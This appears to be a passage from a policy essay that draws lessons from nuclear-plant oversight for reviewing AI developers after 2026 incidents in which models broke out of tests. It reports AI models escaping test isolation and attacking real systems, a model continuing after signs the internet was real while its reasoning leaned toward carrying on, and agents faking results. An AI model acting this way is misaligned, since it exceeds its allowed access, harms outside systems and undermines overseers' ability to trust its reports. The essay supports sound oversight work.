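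OpenAI may have had earlier warnings too. A senator's letter to the company, posted by Capitol Releases, cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). If OpenAI had shared some of those smaller incidents in the spring, Anthropic might have looked sooner. Babcock & Wilcox similarly did not tell its customers about stuck relief valves before Three Mile Island.

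Developers should also share reports because they may use the same test supplier. Irregular built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's incidents happened, and Meta told the BBC that its own incident happened during an Irregular evaluation, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). The two companies' incidents may have had different causes, but when one customer of a supplier has a problem, the others should hear about it quickly. A review body should therefore include test suppliers as members, as INPO includes reactor vendors.

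A reporting system would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a warning about misconfigured tests would have been little use. Whitford (2026) notes in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that American lawmakers have yet to work out how to handle serious testing incidents that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. INPO's event reports are meant for incidents of this kind.

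### Guarding against another Davis-Besse

Reviewers of an AI developer could easily rely too much on its paperwork, as several groups did at Davis-Besse, because the developer's own reports are much quicker to read than millions of records of what its models did.

Reviewers should insist on the raw records. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed another set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company found this set, which included the January incident, while assembling material for METR, so having to hand over the evidence exposed the gap before METR had examined anything.

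Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. It makes more sense to start with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as a log showing that a supposedly isolated machine had contacted the internet. Anthropic did roughly this in its second search. It scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million that stood out. But Claude was reviewing other Claude models and might share their blind spots. Reviewers could repeat part of the search with another developer's model, run on the reviewed company's own computers to protect its secrets.

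Reviewers should also test developers' explanations of incidents. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, an explanation that matched the models' written reasoning. The company then reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards the answer that let it continue, and says the company should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning alone. At Davis-Besse, a similar check would have been to clean the centre of the vessel head and inspect the steel underneath.

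Each developer should also put one person in charge of piecing together minor warning signs. No senior manager at Davis-Besse had that job. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the bias and recklessness that appeared in the 2026 incidents, but its pre-release checks did not show how severe these had become. Someone who had collected the earlier cases might have asked what such a model would do in a badly isolated test, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

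The job would need some protection. The person should see every incident report, including those rated minor, and keep each unexplained sign on an open list until someone finds its cause. The list should go to the chief executive and the review body, because news about Davis-Besse became more favourable as it moved up the NRC. Visiting reviewers could choose a few items the company had closed and ask for the evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It similarly wants companies to track such cases and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst.

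Finally, the company under review should not decide where the reviewers may look. OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation into its Hugging Face incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did that after a crash (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, allowing METR to see records from outside the period of the incidents and employees to tell it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic must consent to any extension.
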